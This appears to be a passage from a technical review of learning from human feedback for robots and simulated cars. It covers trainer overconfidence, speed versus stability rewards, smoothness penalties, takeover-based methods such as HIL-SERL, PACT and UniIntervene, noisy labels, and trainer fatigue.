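To compare the two routes in the example correctly, a trainer has to know that the short one fails one time in ten. A trainer who thinks it never fails will compare 100 − 10c with 100 − 20c and prefer the short route for any step cost c above zero. A trainer may therefore prefer speed because they overestimate the agent's skill.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about an agent's skill change their preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same path, but in one it drove faster and left less room for error. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

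With 46 people in each group, those who had seen a short video of the crash gave more cautious answers about how much speed they wanted than those who had seen one of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and people who had seen no video did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

Dandekar and colleagues studied how feedback affects an agent's training by using simulated trainers and a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. They did not train a car on these answers. The agent took a random action on a fixed share of its steps, and the trainer judged its behaviour using either the correct value for that share or a mistaken one.

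| Share of random actions | Return if the trainer expects none | Return if the trainer expects the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When 30 or 50 per cent of actions were random, agents whose trainers expected perfect control learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. At 10 per cent, however, the overconfident trainers got better results than the accurate ones. Too little confidence also lowered returns. When the agent never acted at random, its return fell from 7.92 to 3.47 if the trainer expected random actions on half of the steps.

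Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing trainers what the current agent does before asking for their preferences. The examples have to be representative, because examples that leave out failures would make trainers want more speed than the agent can handle.

### Fast and aggressive driving

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a driving simulator to follow instructions such as "I'm in a rush". Its reward was a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. GPT-5 proposed weights and limits for each instruction, and experts reviewed them. The table shows the results for three styles of instruction.

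| Instruction | Routes completed successfully | Mean speed | Travel time | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.9 s | 21.6 |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 40.8 s | 28.7 |
| Conservative | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 47.4 s | 34.6 |

Compared with the conservative instruction, the aggressive one cut travel time by 43 per cent and comfort by more than a third, but reduced the success rate by only about four percentage points. Some of the loss of safety was built into the reward, which under aggressive instructions encouraged faster driving and also let the car come closer to a collision before it lost the safety reward. Collisions ended a route immediately, which may have shortened the average travel time if Wang and colleagues included failed routes.

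Another version of the agent kept the three weights fixed. It drove quickly, with travel times of only 20 to 23 seconds, but its comfort scores were lower, at 16 to 22. It was no less successful, completing about 71 per cent of routes whatever the instruction.

Muslimani and colleagues found that speed and reliability can improve together. They trained agents for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* on comparisons that always favoured the faster lap. The reward fitted to these comparisons gave progress along the track seven times its usual weight. The average best lap fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds, and the average number of unfinished laps fell from 5.0 to 1.2. These agents drove alone, so they could not collide with other cars.

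Experts ranked recorded drives from aggressive to timid, and Muslimani and colleagues trained agents to match either end of the ranking. In races against 19 opponents, the aggressive agents finished higher than the timid ones but collided and left the track more often. The experts had treated collisions and leaving the track as signs of aggression, so training agents to match the aggressive end of the ranking encouraged both behaviours. The aggressive agents did not finish significantly higher than agents trained on the game's usual reward.

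These results show that rewards and instructions can make an agent faster and, in some cases, rougher. Dandekar and colleagues' simulations show how preferences based on overconfidence lead to falls. But none of these experiments compared how often agents crashed when their trainers cared more or less about speed. The conclusion that a trainer's own preference for speed can make an agent unstable therefore comes from the arithmetic, and none of these studies measured how often this happens.

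### Keeping speed and stability apart

One remedy is to give the agent a separate reward for each quality, so that asking for speed doesn't also mean asking for rough driving. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a simulated car with separate rewards for speed, comfort, aggressiveness and fuel efficiency. The user can change the weights of these rewards while the car is driving. A further reward covers collisions, staying on the road and making progress, and the user can't reduce its weight.

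Giving comfort more weight reduced the car's average speed and its average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (both p < 0.001). Giving speed more weight made the car faster with little change in acceleration, because it sped up early and then cruised. Aggressiveness raised both acceleration and jerk. A user in a hurry could therefore ask for speed alone. However, the car covered only 57 per cent of a route on average, and Surmann and colleagues did not report collision rates for each preference.

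Making a walking robot more stable sometimes, but not always, slows it down. According to *PCHC* (2026), a humanoid robot set to optimise only for stability strayed least from its path but took shorter strides. *PROMO* (2026) reports that, compared with a balanced setting, a four-legged robot's stability setting reduced its maximum body tilt by 59 per cent in fast movement and kept it closer to its intended position. In slow movement, the tilt fell by only 9 per cent.

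Trainers can also judge each quality separately. *MAPL* (2026) collects separate comparisons of how well a four-legged robot keeps to the requested speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. This could help when raters overlook smoothness in an overall verdict, but AI models made the comparisons, so it is not yet known whether people would judge each quality well.

A safety constraint sets a limit on failure that the agent may not exceed, however much time it would save. If the programmer allows a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, the agent in the first example has to take the long route, whatever the step cost. At a step cost of 1.5, the short route is worth 75 and the long one 70, so the constraint lowers the return by 5 points and adds ten steps. If the programmer penalises failure instead, the agent can still choose to fail more often when that saves enough time. For the constraint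 to work, at least one route has to meet the limit, and the agent needs a good estimate of how often each route fails.

### Penalising abrupt actions

Agents often learn rapid, jittery control because it earns more task reward, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026). Rewarding a robot arm only for success can make its movements rougher, even when no trainer asks it to hurry. *SmoothVLA* (2026) found that average jerk was 0.402 for a policy trained this way with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.374 for one trained only on demonstrations.

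The usual remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever the action changes. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses

r = −‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖,

the size of the difference between the present action and the previous one. If a throttle goes from 0 to 1 in a single step, the penalty is 1. If it rises by 0.1 in each of ten steps, the total penalty is also 1. This formula therefore discourages an agent from switching back and forth, but not from making one sudden change. Squaring each difference would leave the sudden change at 1 and reduce the gradual one to 0.1. The comfort setting in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) squares jerk in this way, so one large jolt costs more than several small ones.

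Penalties of this kind reduce the reward for continuing an episode, so an agent that can end the episode by falling over may get more reward by doing so. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) instead gives a positive reward that is largest when the action doesn't change and shrinks towards zero as the change grows. This removes the incentive to fall early, but the robot earns the full smoothness reward by holding still, so the task reward has to be large enough to get it moving.

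Smoothness penalties can also make a robot worse at its task. In tests of a humanoid robot that had to copy movements, *Athena-WBC* (2026) found that removing these penalties raised the success rate but made the measured jerk in the robot's actions about four times as large, from 0.49 to 2.01. Filtering the agent's actions reduces jitter without changing the reward, but the robot then reacts more slowly when pushed.

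A different learning method may reduce jerk without this drawback. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) compared two methods on a real robot arm that had to place an orange, with 20 attempts each. One method, ZPRL, adjusts a compact internal signal in an existing policy. It produced 47 per cent less jerk than the other at a similar average speed.

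## When the trainer takes over the controls

A penalty for jerky or dangerous movements works slowly, because the robot has to make many of them before it learns to avoid them. A trainer who can take over the controls can stop a bad movement at once and show the robot a better one. When the trainer lets go, the robot continues from where the trainer left it.

An agent can learn from the trainer's actions by copying them. HG-DAgger, a widely used imitation method, trains the policy to produce the trainer's action in the states where the trainer took over. It uses no reward, so it copies a clumsy correction as closely as a good one.

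A reinforcement learning agent learns from a trainer's correction as it does from any other experience. Q-learning uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state, so it doesn't matter who chose the action. Suppose a trainer steers a robot to the goal in 20 steps and the robot later finds a 10-step route. At γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 at the goal has a discounted value of 0.68 at the start of the trainer's route and 0.83 at the start of the robot's, so the robot switches to its own route, whereas a robot that only copied the trainer would keep taking the longer one.

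### HIL-SERL

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used their system, HIL-SERL, to train real robot arms in tasks such as pressing a memory card into a motherboard and threading a timing belt over two pulleys. Many later researchers have extended HIL-SERL or compared new methods with it.

The trainer first operates the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier learns from these to recognise success in camera images. During training, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in grasping tasks. The trainer also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.

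HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. One holds the demonstrations and the trainer's corrections, and the other holds everything that happens during training, including the corrections. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so the trainer's actions make up at least half of every batch, even if the trainer steers only occasionally.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation, mostly HG-DAgger with a similar number of takeovers. They tested each policy 100 times per task.

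| Task | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Passing an object between arms | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Most tasks needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt task needed 6. The average success rates cover 12 tasks. In two of these, takeovers were impractical, so the imitation policy learned from demonstrations alone. Without those two, its average success rate is 54.2 per cent.

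The difference in speed is clearest in the cable task, where imitation was nearly as reliable as HIL-SERL but took 70 per cent longer. Luo and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's speed to discounting. The robots became faster than the behaviour their trainers had shown them, without becoming less reliable.

Takeovers contributed a good deal to these results. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, the robot inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of trials and never fitted a part to a car dashboard. With takeovers, it succeeded at both tasks every time.

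Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when the trainer took over to make specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. They advise against persistently using long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because the robot then overestimates the value of its actions and learning can become unstable. They did use long takeovers at first, when the robot could do little alone, but made them shorter and rarer as it improved. An impatient trainer might instead keep finishing the task whenever the robot struggles.

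### Credit for a rescue

When a trainer finishes the task, the robot's earlier mistakes can look like part of a successful attempt. Suppose a robot moves a block the wrong way for 10 steps, and the trainer then takes 20 steps to put the block in its hole. The attempt earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the robot can learn a value of about 0.56 for its first wrong move. Without the trainer, the same move might have led to failure and been worth nothing.

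*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method for removing this undeserved credit. PACT first trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the start of a bad stretch. The stretch ends when progress begins to rise steadily again, or at the takeover if it never does.

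PACT then compares the trainer's first action with the action the robot would have taken at that moment. By taking over, the trainer has shown that they prefer their own action, so the robot's value estimates should favour it too. If the estimates are 0.7 for the robot's action and 0.5 for the trainer's, PACT subtracts the difference of 0.2 from the values it is learning at the end of the bad stretch. It subtracts about 0.04 halfway through the stretch and 0.01 at the start, because the early moves are less clearly to blame. If the estimates already favour the trainer's action, it subtracts nothing. PACT also moves the policy towards the trainer's action and away from the robot's.

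In five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL. The trainer was in control for 32.3 per cent of steps, down from 47.1 per cent, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. The success rate rose most in the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where it went from 10 to 62.5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also compared the robot's value estimates for the bad stretches with the returns it received. In all five tasks, HIL-SERL's estimates were above the returns, by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's were below them, by 0.04 to 0.15. But the trainer had rescued these attempts, so the returns were higher than the robot would have earned alone. PACT's lower estimates may therefore be closer to what the robot could achieve without help. PACT depends on finding the bad stretches correctly, and Liu and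 colleagues warn that this is harder when a successful attempt repeats movements or doesn't progress steadily.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward for the last few moves before a takeover. The penalty is largest for the final move and shrinks for earlier ones. With a penalty of 0.1 that halves at each step back, for example, the final move would lose 0.1, the one before it 0.05 and the one before that 0.025. Only the first few takeovers in an attempt trigger penalties, so that a difficult attempt can still earn more from success than it loses.

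Their robot starts with a fixed policy learned from demonstrations and learns only what to add to that policy's actions. If the fixed policy would move the arm 3 millimetres left and the trainer moves it 1 millimetre right, the robot learns to add 4 millimetres to the right. After ten minutes of training, this method did better than HIL-SERL in all five tasks, which included inserting pegs and routing a cable. Learning directly from the trainer's corrections was critical to its performance, while the penalties mainly made training more efficient.

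Penalising every takeover assumes that the trainer had a good reason for it. If a trainer takes over only because the arm is slow, Res-HIL penalises moves that were working, and the robot may learn to avoid a careful approach. PACT would leave the value estimates unchanged if the robot's estimated progress had not fallen, but it would still push the policy towards the trainer's action. Iavorskaia and colleagues had trainers take over when the robot's movement was likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot couldn't undo, and hand back control once it could recover. This rule should prevent needless takeovers.

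### Taking over too late

Trainers can also wait too long to take over. Late feedback attaches praise to the wrong action, but a late takeover changes what the trainer can demonstrate. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns how to swerve away from trees but not how to stay on the road.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) uses a threshold, α, to represent how late a trainer intervenes. The trainer adds up the agent's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total exceeds α. With an error of 0.1 at every step and a window of 30 steps, a trainer with α = 1 takes over at the eleventh step and one with α = 2 at the twenty-first. A trainer with α = 4 never takes over, because the total never exceeds 3, but would still react at once to a single error larger than 4. A trainer with a high threshold therefore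 corrects many large errors and few small ones.

Zhu and colleagues measured the harm from late corrections by using HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid to move. They compared equally large sets of early and late corrections. The average reward fell from 4,165 with early corrections to 3,343 with late ones, and the failure rate roughly tripled. A program made the corrections because the humanoid is too difficult for people to control. The humanoid learned only by imitation, so the comparison doesn't show how much late takeovers would harm an agent that also learns from a task reward.

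In their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the trainer grades how late each takeover was. A grade of 1 means the agent had made a minor mistake, 2 that it would crash within ten steps or had made some other serious mistake, 3 that it needed help immediately, and 4 that it was too late to save it. These grades serve as rough values of α.

LfDI uses the grades to learn a cost function, which predicts how bad each action is. If one stretch of driving led to a takeover at grade 3, its errors must have added up to more than 3. If another stretch led to no takeover while the trainer's threshold was 2, its errors added up to less than 2, so the first stretch was worse. A stretch with a takeover at grade 1 can't be ranked against a stretch with no takeover at grade 3, because either total could be larger. The algorithm uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the cost function to the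 pairs it can rank, with total cost in place of total reward.

These comparisons alone gave poor results, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the expert's actions by random amounts and trained the cost function to predict the size of each change. The final policy imitates the expert where the expert was in control and keeps the predicted cost low everywhere.

People acted as trainers in three driving simulations. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. EIL, an earlier method, treats driving shortly before a takeover as bad and much earlier driving as good.

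| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the motorway, LfDI also used extra drives without a trainer. When these drives were left out, its failure rate was 50 per cent, still well below HG-DAgger's 85 per cent. It drove slightly more slowly than HG-DAgger but travelled almost twice as far. EIL drove fastest and failed every time. According to Zhu and colleagues, late takeovers make EIL too optimistic, because it counts the risky driving before the trainer reacts as good. In the humanoid task, LfDI's failure rate was about 40 per cent lower than HG-DAgger's.

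Trainers in the driving experiments sometimes took over late on purpose, because the researchers had asked them to tolerate more error as the car improved. At other times they were late without meaning to be, either because they didn't react in time or because they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. Waiting gives the agent a chance to correct itself, but if the agent fails, the trainer can only show it how to escape from a bad position.

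### When people choose to take over

People's reasons for taking over depend partly on what they expect from the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that tried to place coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm to a different place. Without intervention, the competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts and the incompetent version in 25 per cent. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, though it was following fixed plans.

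People more often held back necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and more often gave unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.0171). The researchers had expected the opposite: that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss some of its mistakes, and would correct the incompetent one when it didn't need help. People also reacted to smaller deviations by the competent robot, unless its movements hid where it was going.

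If trainers behaved like this while a robot was learning, the robot would get too little help at the start, when it fails most often, and too much later, when it needs to practise on its own. This is only an inference, because each participant saw a robot whose skill stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues asked participants about trust and workload but did not measure impatience, so their experiment doesn't show that impatience caused the unnecessary corrections. The experiments with HIL-SERL and the methods that followed it also don't show trainers taking over early because they were impatient. The effects of impatient takeovers therefore have to be inferred from what happens when takeovers are long, unnecessary or badly timed for other reasons.

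The timing of a takeover carries information about what the trainer thinks of the robot's behaviour. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections by 120 people in a similar task. They assumed that the trainer's opinion of the robot falls steadily in the moments before a takeover, and fitted a value function in which each moment is worth less than the one before. A second model used the recent trend in these values to predict the time left until the takeover, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. The error was about 1.1 seconds when they instead assumed that the trainer's opinion rises to a peak and then falls.

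These predictions covered only attempts that ended in a takeover, so they show when a trainer will take over but not whether one will. The model was also given the robot's correct goal. The predictions can't separate impatience from concern about a mistake. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the values to train a robot.

### Clumsy and mistaken corrections

A trainer who takes over at the right moment may still control the robot badly, especially if it is a humanoid, with many joints and complicated hands. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at the robot maker XPENG and several universities, describes a system in which the trainer wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot's whole body by moving their own. Before taking over, the trainer has to copy the robot's current pose as closely as possible. Even skilled trainers then often hesitated, pulled the robot's hand back or spent time getting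 used to its position.

Copying these corrections made the robot worse at both erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. After training with HG-DAgger, it did less well than a policy that had learned only from demonstrations, and it often hesitated, as the trainers had.

The ROVE method separates the awkward start of each takeover from the part where the trainer makes progress. It subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 points for each failure by the robot. It also subtracts 500 points when the awkward part ends, so the actions before that point get little credit for the rescue. If the rest of the task takes 200 steps, the value is about −700 just before that point and about −200 just after it.

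The same situation may have led to both good and bad recoveries. Averaging them would make the situation look worse than it needs to be, so the method gives more weight to outcomes that are better than its current estimate. The ordinary average of two equally common outcomes, −200 and −700, is −450. If better outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the estimate rises to −250. The policy then learns which actions did better than these estimates, instead of copying everything the trainer did. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success at erasing the whiteboard rose from 45.0 to 80.0 per cent, and success with the toaster rose from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent.

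OHP-RL treats a takeover as a preference that may be wrong. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, record both the trainer's action and the one the robot was about to take. The policy moves towards the first and away from the second, but how far it moves depends on a gate:

β(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−A)), where A = Q(s, trainer's action) − Q(s, robot's current action).

If the two actions look equally good, β is 0.5. It rises to 0.62 if the trainer's action looks 0.5 better and falls to 0.38 if it looks 0.5 worse. An old correction therefore loses influence once the robot has found a better action. A small network learns these values of β and learns to keep β low in situations where the trainer didn't take over, so that corrections don't spread to places where they may not apply.

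One of the tasks was to press a bell from above without tipping it over. Robots trained without the preference part of the method tended to rush to touch the bell and often moved sideways near its surface. Discounting favoured speed, although nobody had asked for it. With the full method, the robot approached from above and pressed the bell successfully in every test. This safer approach took 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for HIL-SERL.

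Mo and colleagues tested crude corrections in a harder task, moving a bag of sand. The trainer only moved the arm away from danger, instead of guiding it towards the task. The success rate fell from 68 to 52 per cent with OHP-RL, and from 66 to 30 per cent with SILRI, a method that partly imitates the trainer. Crude corrections can thus keep a robot safe and still slow its learning, but they do less harm if the algorithm doesn't treat them as the right way to do the task.

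### Letting a program take over

If trainers are inconsistent about when to take over, a program could make the decision. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to watch the robot, detect when it has stopped making progress and steer it out of trouble. The model estimates a value V, which rises towards 1 as the robot nears success. It then compares the recent gains in V with the gain ε that it expects at each step:

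risk = (1 − V) × sum over recent steps of [ε − gain in V],

with older steps counting for less. If V has been stuck at 0.3 for five steps and ε is 0.02, the risk is 0.7 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.07, leaving out the lower weight of older steps. At V = 0.9, the same delay gives a risk of only 0.01, so the model waits longer when the robot has nearly finished. One poor step also has little effect, which matters because a robot often seems to lose ground for a moment while it aligns or regrips an object.

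When the risk passes a threshold, the model retrieves a similar situation from its memory of earlier takeovers and moves the robot towards a good position that followed it. In five real tasks, adding this model to HIL-SERL raised the average success rate from 81 to 88 per cent. Deng and colleagues report a gain of 8.6 per cent, which is relative to the original 81. The share of steps with a person in control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent, a drop of 57 per cent. That share excludes the model's own takeovers, so the robot's need for help didn't necessarily fall by as much.

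How long the model waits before taking over depends on ε, the threshold and the accuracy of its value estimates. Deng and colleagues warn that poor estimates can make it take over too early or too late, mistakes that people also make. Its standard for normal progress comes from earlier data and doesn't change as the robot improves.

*UniIntervene++* addresses this by learning when to help during training. It chooses between leaving the robot alone, guiding it back towards a successful demonstration and running a sequence of programmed movements. Each kind of help carries a small penalty, which encourages the program to stop helping when the robot can manage. But if the program keeps helping, it might never detect that the robot can manage. It therefore occasionally leaves the robot alone for a set number of steps and checks whether the robot makes enough progress without straying too far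 from the demonstrated path. These periods get longer after several successes in a row and shorter after a dangerous deviation.

Across five tasks, the newer version had an average success rate of 89.67 per cent, compared with 83.67 per cent for both HIL-SERL and the earlier UniIntervene. People controlled the robot for 0.77 per cent of steps, compared with 54.03 per cent with HIL-SERL and 18.84 per cent with the earlier UniIntervene, though they could still stop the robot in an emergency. The earlier version did slightly better at wiping a whiteboard, with a success rate of 90 per cent compared with 86.67 per cent.

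## Trainers who are slow, mistaken, tired or frustrated

Letting a program handle takeovers reduces the trainer's work, but most methods still need a person who watches closely and judges well. People differ in how well they do this, and anyone may make mistakes, lose concentration or get annoyed.

### Skill and reaction time

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the trainer matters by studying the 50 trainers whose recorded feedback Ji and Chen later reused. The trainers knew nothing about the algorithm or the three games (bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek). They scored the agent for ten minutes by hovering a mouse over a window. The algorithm added each score to the task reward, and the agent learned from the sum with γ = 0.99. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the trainer's scores, and its predictions replaced those scores for another ten minutes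 after the trainer stopped.

Before training, everyone took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when a screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, solved two kinds of puzzle about rotating and fitting shapes, and picked out a maze after watching an agent move through it.

In bowling, having a trainer made little difference. In the other two games, agents with the 15 trainers who scored highest on the tests had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than agents that used the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and reached the same level in half the time. With all 50 trainers, the average agent still did much better than one without a trainer. It also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, perhaps partly because Deep TAMER does not use the task reward.

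Guidance may have helped by making agents explore sooner. In the treasure hunt, agents guided by the 15 top-scoring trainers uncovered the maze faster than unaided agents during the first ten minutes, but the unaided agents caught up by the end.

People who did better on the tests as a whole trained better agents (p = 0.001), and the two shape puzzles predicted success best. People with faster reactions trained better hide-and-seek agents. This may be partly because the algorithm used the same reaction time for everyone. In hide-and-seek, it matched each score from the trainer with what the agent had been doing one second earlier, a delay the researchers chose by trying the game themselves. If a trainer takes two seconds to react, the algorithm credits whatever the agent did a second after the behaviour the trainer liked. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether adjusting the delay to each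 person would help slower trainers. People who did well on the tests may also have been more motivated or more used to computer games, so the correlation doesn't prove that the tested abilities made them better trainers.

### Wrong labels

In COACH, a mistaken "wrong" pushes the policy away from a good action just as hard as a correct one pushes it away from a bad action. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, measured how much such mistakes harm learning in cart pole, the lunar lander and a small maze with a locked door. The trainer was a program that approved when the agent chose the same action as an expert policy and disapproved otherwise, but it reversed a fixed share of its labels at random, from none to 40 per cent.

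With unlimited feedback in cart pole, Deep COACH eventually learned the task even when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. A limit of 1,000 labels was enough when all of them were correct, but agents did much worse as the errors increased, and some lost skills they had already gained. The pattern was the same in the lander task with a limit of 5,000 labels.

At the same error rate, a trainer who leaves early does more harm than one who stays. Suppose 40 per cent of labels are wrong, and the agent follows the majority of the labels for an action. The majority is wrong 32 per cent of the time with five labels, but only about 2 per cent of the time with 101.

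Li and colleagues reduced the damage from wrong labels by adding a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the trainer would approve of an action in a given state. It first learns from a few labels known to be correct, then checks each batch of the trainer's labels by calculating −log of the probability it had assigned to each one. If the classifier assigns a 90 per cent probability to an action being right and the trainer labels it "right", the result is 0.1. If the trainer labels it "wrong", the result is 2.3, and the label looks suspicious.

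If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, the algorithm keeps the 70 per cent that look least suspicious, or about 179 in a batch of 256. It also reverses some of the most suspicious labels, since an action mistakenly labelled "wrong" must be "right". The policy and the classifier then both learn from the cleaned batch. Retraining the classifier is important because the agent keeps reaching new states. In cart pole with 30 per cent errors, a version that discarded labels but did not reverse any eventually kept a set that was about 95 per cent correct. This share fell over time when the classifier stopped learning after its initial training.

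The full method learned well in cart pole with 30 per cent errors, while ordinary Deep COACH was very unstable. With 40 per cent errors, the full method still learned, though unsteadily, and Deep COACH failed. In the lander task, the full method did better than Deep COACH at both error rates, but at 40 per cent it finished below the 200 points that count as success. Adding the same filter to Deep TAMER also helped.

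The filter relies on conditions that may not hold with a real trainer. The programmer has to know the error rate and, for the best results, have some labels that are known to be correct. When the initial labels had the same error rate as the rest, the method still worked with 10 or 20 per cent errors but got worse at 30. The simulated errors were also independent. A distracted trainer who sometimes presses the wrong key may produce errors like these, but a short-sighted trainer repeats the same mistake. If the trainer always scolds the mountain car for rolling back, the classifier could learn that mistake too, unless the initial labels had taught it otherwise. Li and colleagues leave tests with people and errors that depend on the situation to later work.

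### Attention and fatigue

Trainers get tired and make mistakes. *Interaction considerations in learning from humans* links some of their shortcomings as teachers to cognitive load, the share of working memory in use. As the load rises, people are more easily distracted and perform worse.

A programmer might try to keep trainers attentive by making the agent behave worse when trainers give less feedback. Knox, Glass and colleagues tried this in *How humans teach agents*, with 79 students who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In one group, the agent always chose the action with the highest predicted approval. In a second group, it often chose worse actions when its trainer's recent feedback had dropped. In a third group, the agent misbehaved just as much, but in response to the feedback record of someone in the second group, so its misbehaviour did not depend on how much feedback its own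 trainer gave.

The agent in the second group reacted quickly because its measure of recent feedback gave each move only a fifth of the weight of the next one. If a trainer who had responded to every move skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2, then rose to 0.84 after the next response.

Across all the students analysed, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Well-behaved agents learned to play better than those in the second group (p = 0.015) and the third (p = 0.024). The researchers switched off the misbehaviour before testing what the agents had learned, so the bad moves had harmed learning itself.

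Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, because misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. In this group, the ten trainers whose agents reacted to them gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 with well-behaved agents, but the evidence was weak (p < 0.1). Even in this group, more feedback did not lead to better play.

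Knox and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback on bad moves may teach an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help it find the best. Alternatively, the agents' misbehaviour may have frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse. They suggest separating these explanations by relabelling the same moves with one fixed rule and checking whether the difference between the agents remains, but they had not done this.

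Showing trainers how well the agent is doing can also increase feedback. In another Tetris experiment, 51 people trained TAMER agents whenever they liked over seven days. Some saw a graph of the lines cleared in each game, some saw a graph of how unsure the agent was about each move, and the rest saw neither. Both graphs led people to give significantly more feedback, especially the uncertainty graph. Agents trained with the uncertainty graph had the lowest final average score, 645 lines per game, compared with 927 without a graph and 1,242 with the performance graph, but these differences were not significant. The agents in the uncertainty group may have scored low because people gave feedback to reduce the uncertainty shown on the graph instead of to improve the agent's play.

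Trainers may give less feedback over time because they are tired, or because the agent has improved and they see less to correct, as policy-dependent feedback would also predict. Having the same person train several agents from scratch helps separate these explanations. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had 24 people each guide four agents through a maze in Minecraft, in an order that varied between people. For three of the four kinds of agent, people gave less advice if they met that agent in the second half of the session. The agents' progress can't explain this, because later agents knew no more at the start than earlier ones.

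Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people had become tired or lost interest. People may also have needed fewer instructions because they had got to know the maze. The F value printed for the effect of order (0.25) doesn't match its p-value (0.003), but an F of about 9, calculated from the other numbers in the table, does. In a second experiment with 30 people and a maze that contained water, the effect of order was not significant (p = 0.078).

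### Giving the trainer a break

If trainers get tired, a robot can ask for less of their time. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) let trainers do something else while a robot learned to sort four cups by colour. The robot interpreted their feedback with the Advise rule, assuming that 90 per cent of labels were correct. It asked for attention only if no action in its current state had received more approval than disapproval and it had taken a minimum number of actions since its last request. When the trainer was watching, it tried actions they had approved or not yet seen, and at other times it kept to approved actions where it could.

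Twelve people each taught the robot in three rounds of 12 actions while copying out lists of words by hand. In one round, they chose when to watch. In another, the robot asked at fixed intervals, and in the third it asked only when it was unsure.

| What decided when the trainer watched | Actions with feedback | Words copied | Annoyance (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer's own choice | 5.8 | 77 | 1.83 |
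| Requests at fixed intervals | 4.0 | 120 | 1.50 |
| Requests only when unsure | 3.0 | 136 | 1.33 |

The differences in feedback and in words copied were significant, but the differences in annoyance were not. Left to themselves, people watched the robot more than they needed to, so they showed no sign of wanting to get away from it. However, the experiment was short and the robot was new to most of them, so they might behave differently after a month.

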